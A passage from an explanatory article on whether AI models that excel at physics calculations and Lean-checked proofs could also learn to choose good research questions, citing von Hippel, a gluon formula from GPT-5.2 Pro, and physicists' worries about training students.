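The record of results is more persuasive. Von Hippel doubts that a model could have done the nine-loop calculation six months earlier, and argues that anyone who expects progress to stop needs to give a reason. Experts have often been wrong about where progress will stop. 新智元 recounts von Hippel's example of Go players, who thought their game was too complicated for computers even after one had beaten the world chess champion, but a program later beat the best Go players.

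Almost all the tasks in this record have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or satisfying the conditions on the nine-loop amplitude. Choosing a good research question has no comparable test, so a model could improve quickly at calculation without getting better at choosing questions. It could also improve at both without anyone measuring its progress in choosing questions. Physicists could help measure this by rating research questions from agents and colleagues without knowing the source, then checking a year later which questions had led to useful results.

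Researchers can also make more of physics checkable, which is another reason for optimism. Von Hippel points out that an AI can use Lean to check its own work during training, so a model should improve faster at any part of physics that people can express in Lean. The Yang–Mills proof is a first step, because a theory with precise axioms can be the starting point for further proofs.

Proofs could matter even for quantum gravity, where many disputes are about what a theory implies. For instance, supporters of loop quantum gravity think it can describe a world like ours, while critics think it fails to produce a sensible space and time. If someone gave the theory precise axioms, a proof might settle the question.

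A proof of that kind could rule out a theory, but it could not show that a surviving one is true. Von Hippel accepts that showing this ultimately takes experiments. *It Got to My Field* also describes solving quantum gravity as a matter of "which bullets you're willing to bite", meaning which awkward consequences a physicist will accept. More skill at calculation would make those consequences clearer but would not settle which ones to accept.

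The gluon formula gives the optimists some support on a smaller scale. GPT-5.2 Pro did more than follow a known procedure, since it proposed a general formula that nobody had written down. But it could work from a pattern in the smaller cases, and the formula could be checked with the recursion.

Another reason to think that calculation could lead to judgement is that it does for people. 虎嗅网 describes long calculations as a rite of passage through which young physicists develop intuition. For the same reason, many of them worry about their prospects now that AI can do this work, and Suvrat Raju, who helped to coordinate TheoPhysEval, has paused taking on new PhD students. Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors should now give beginners such problems only for practice, not to obtain a new result.

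A model that learns from millions of calculations might develop something similar. But students also learn from supervisors, referees and colleagues whether a result was worth having, while a verifier that checks only the final answer rewards solving a dull problem as much as solving an important one.
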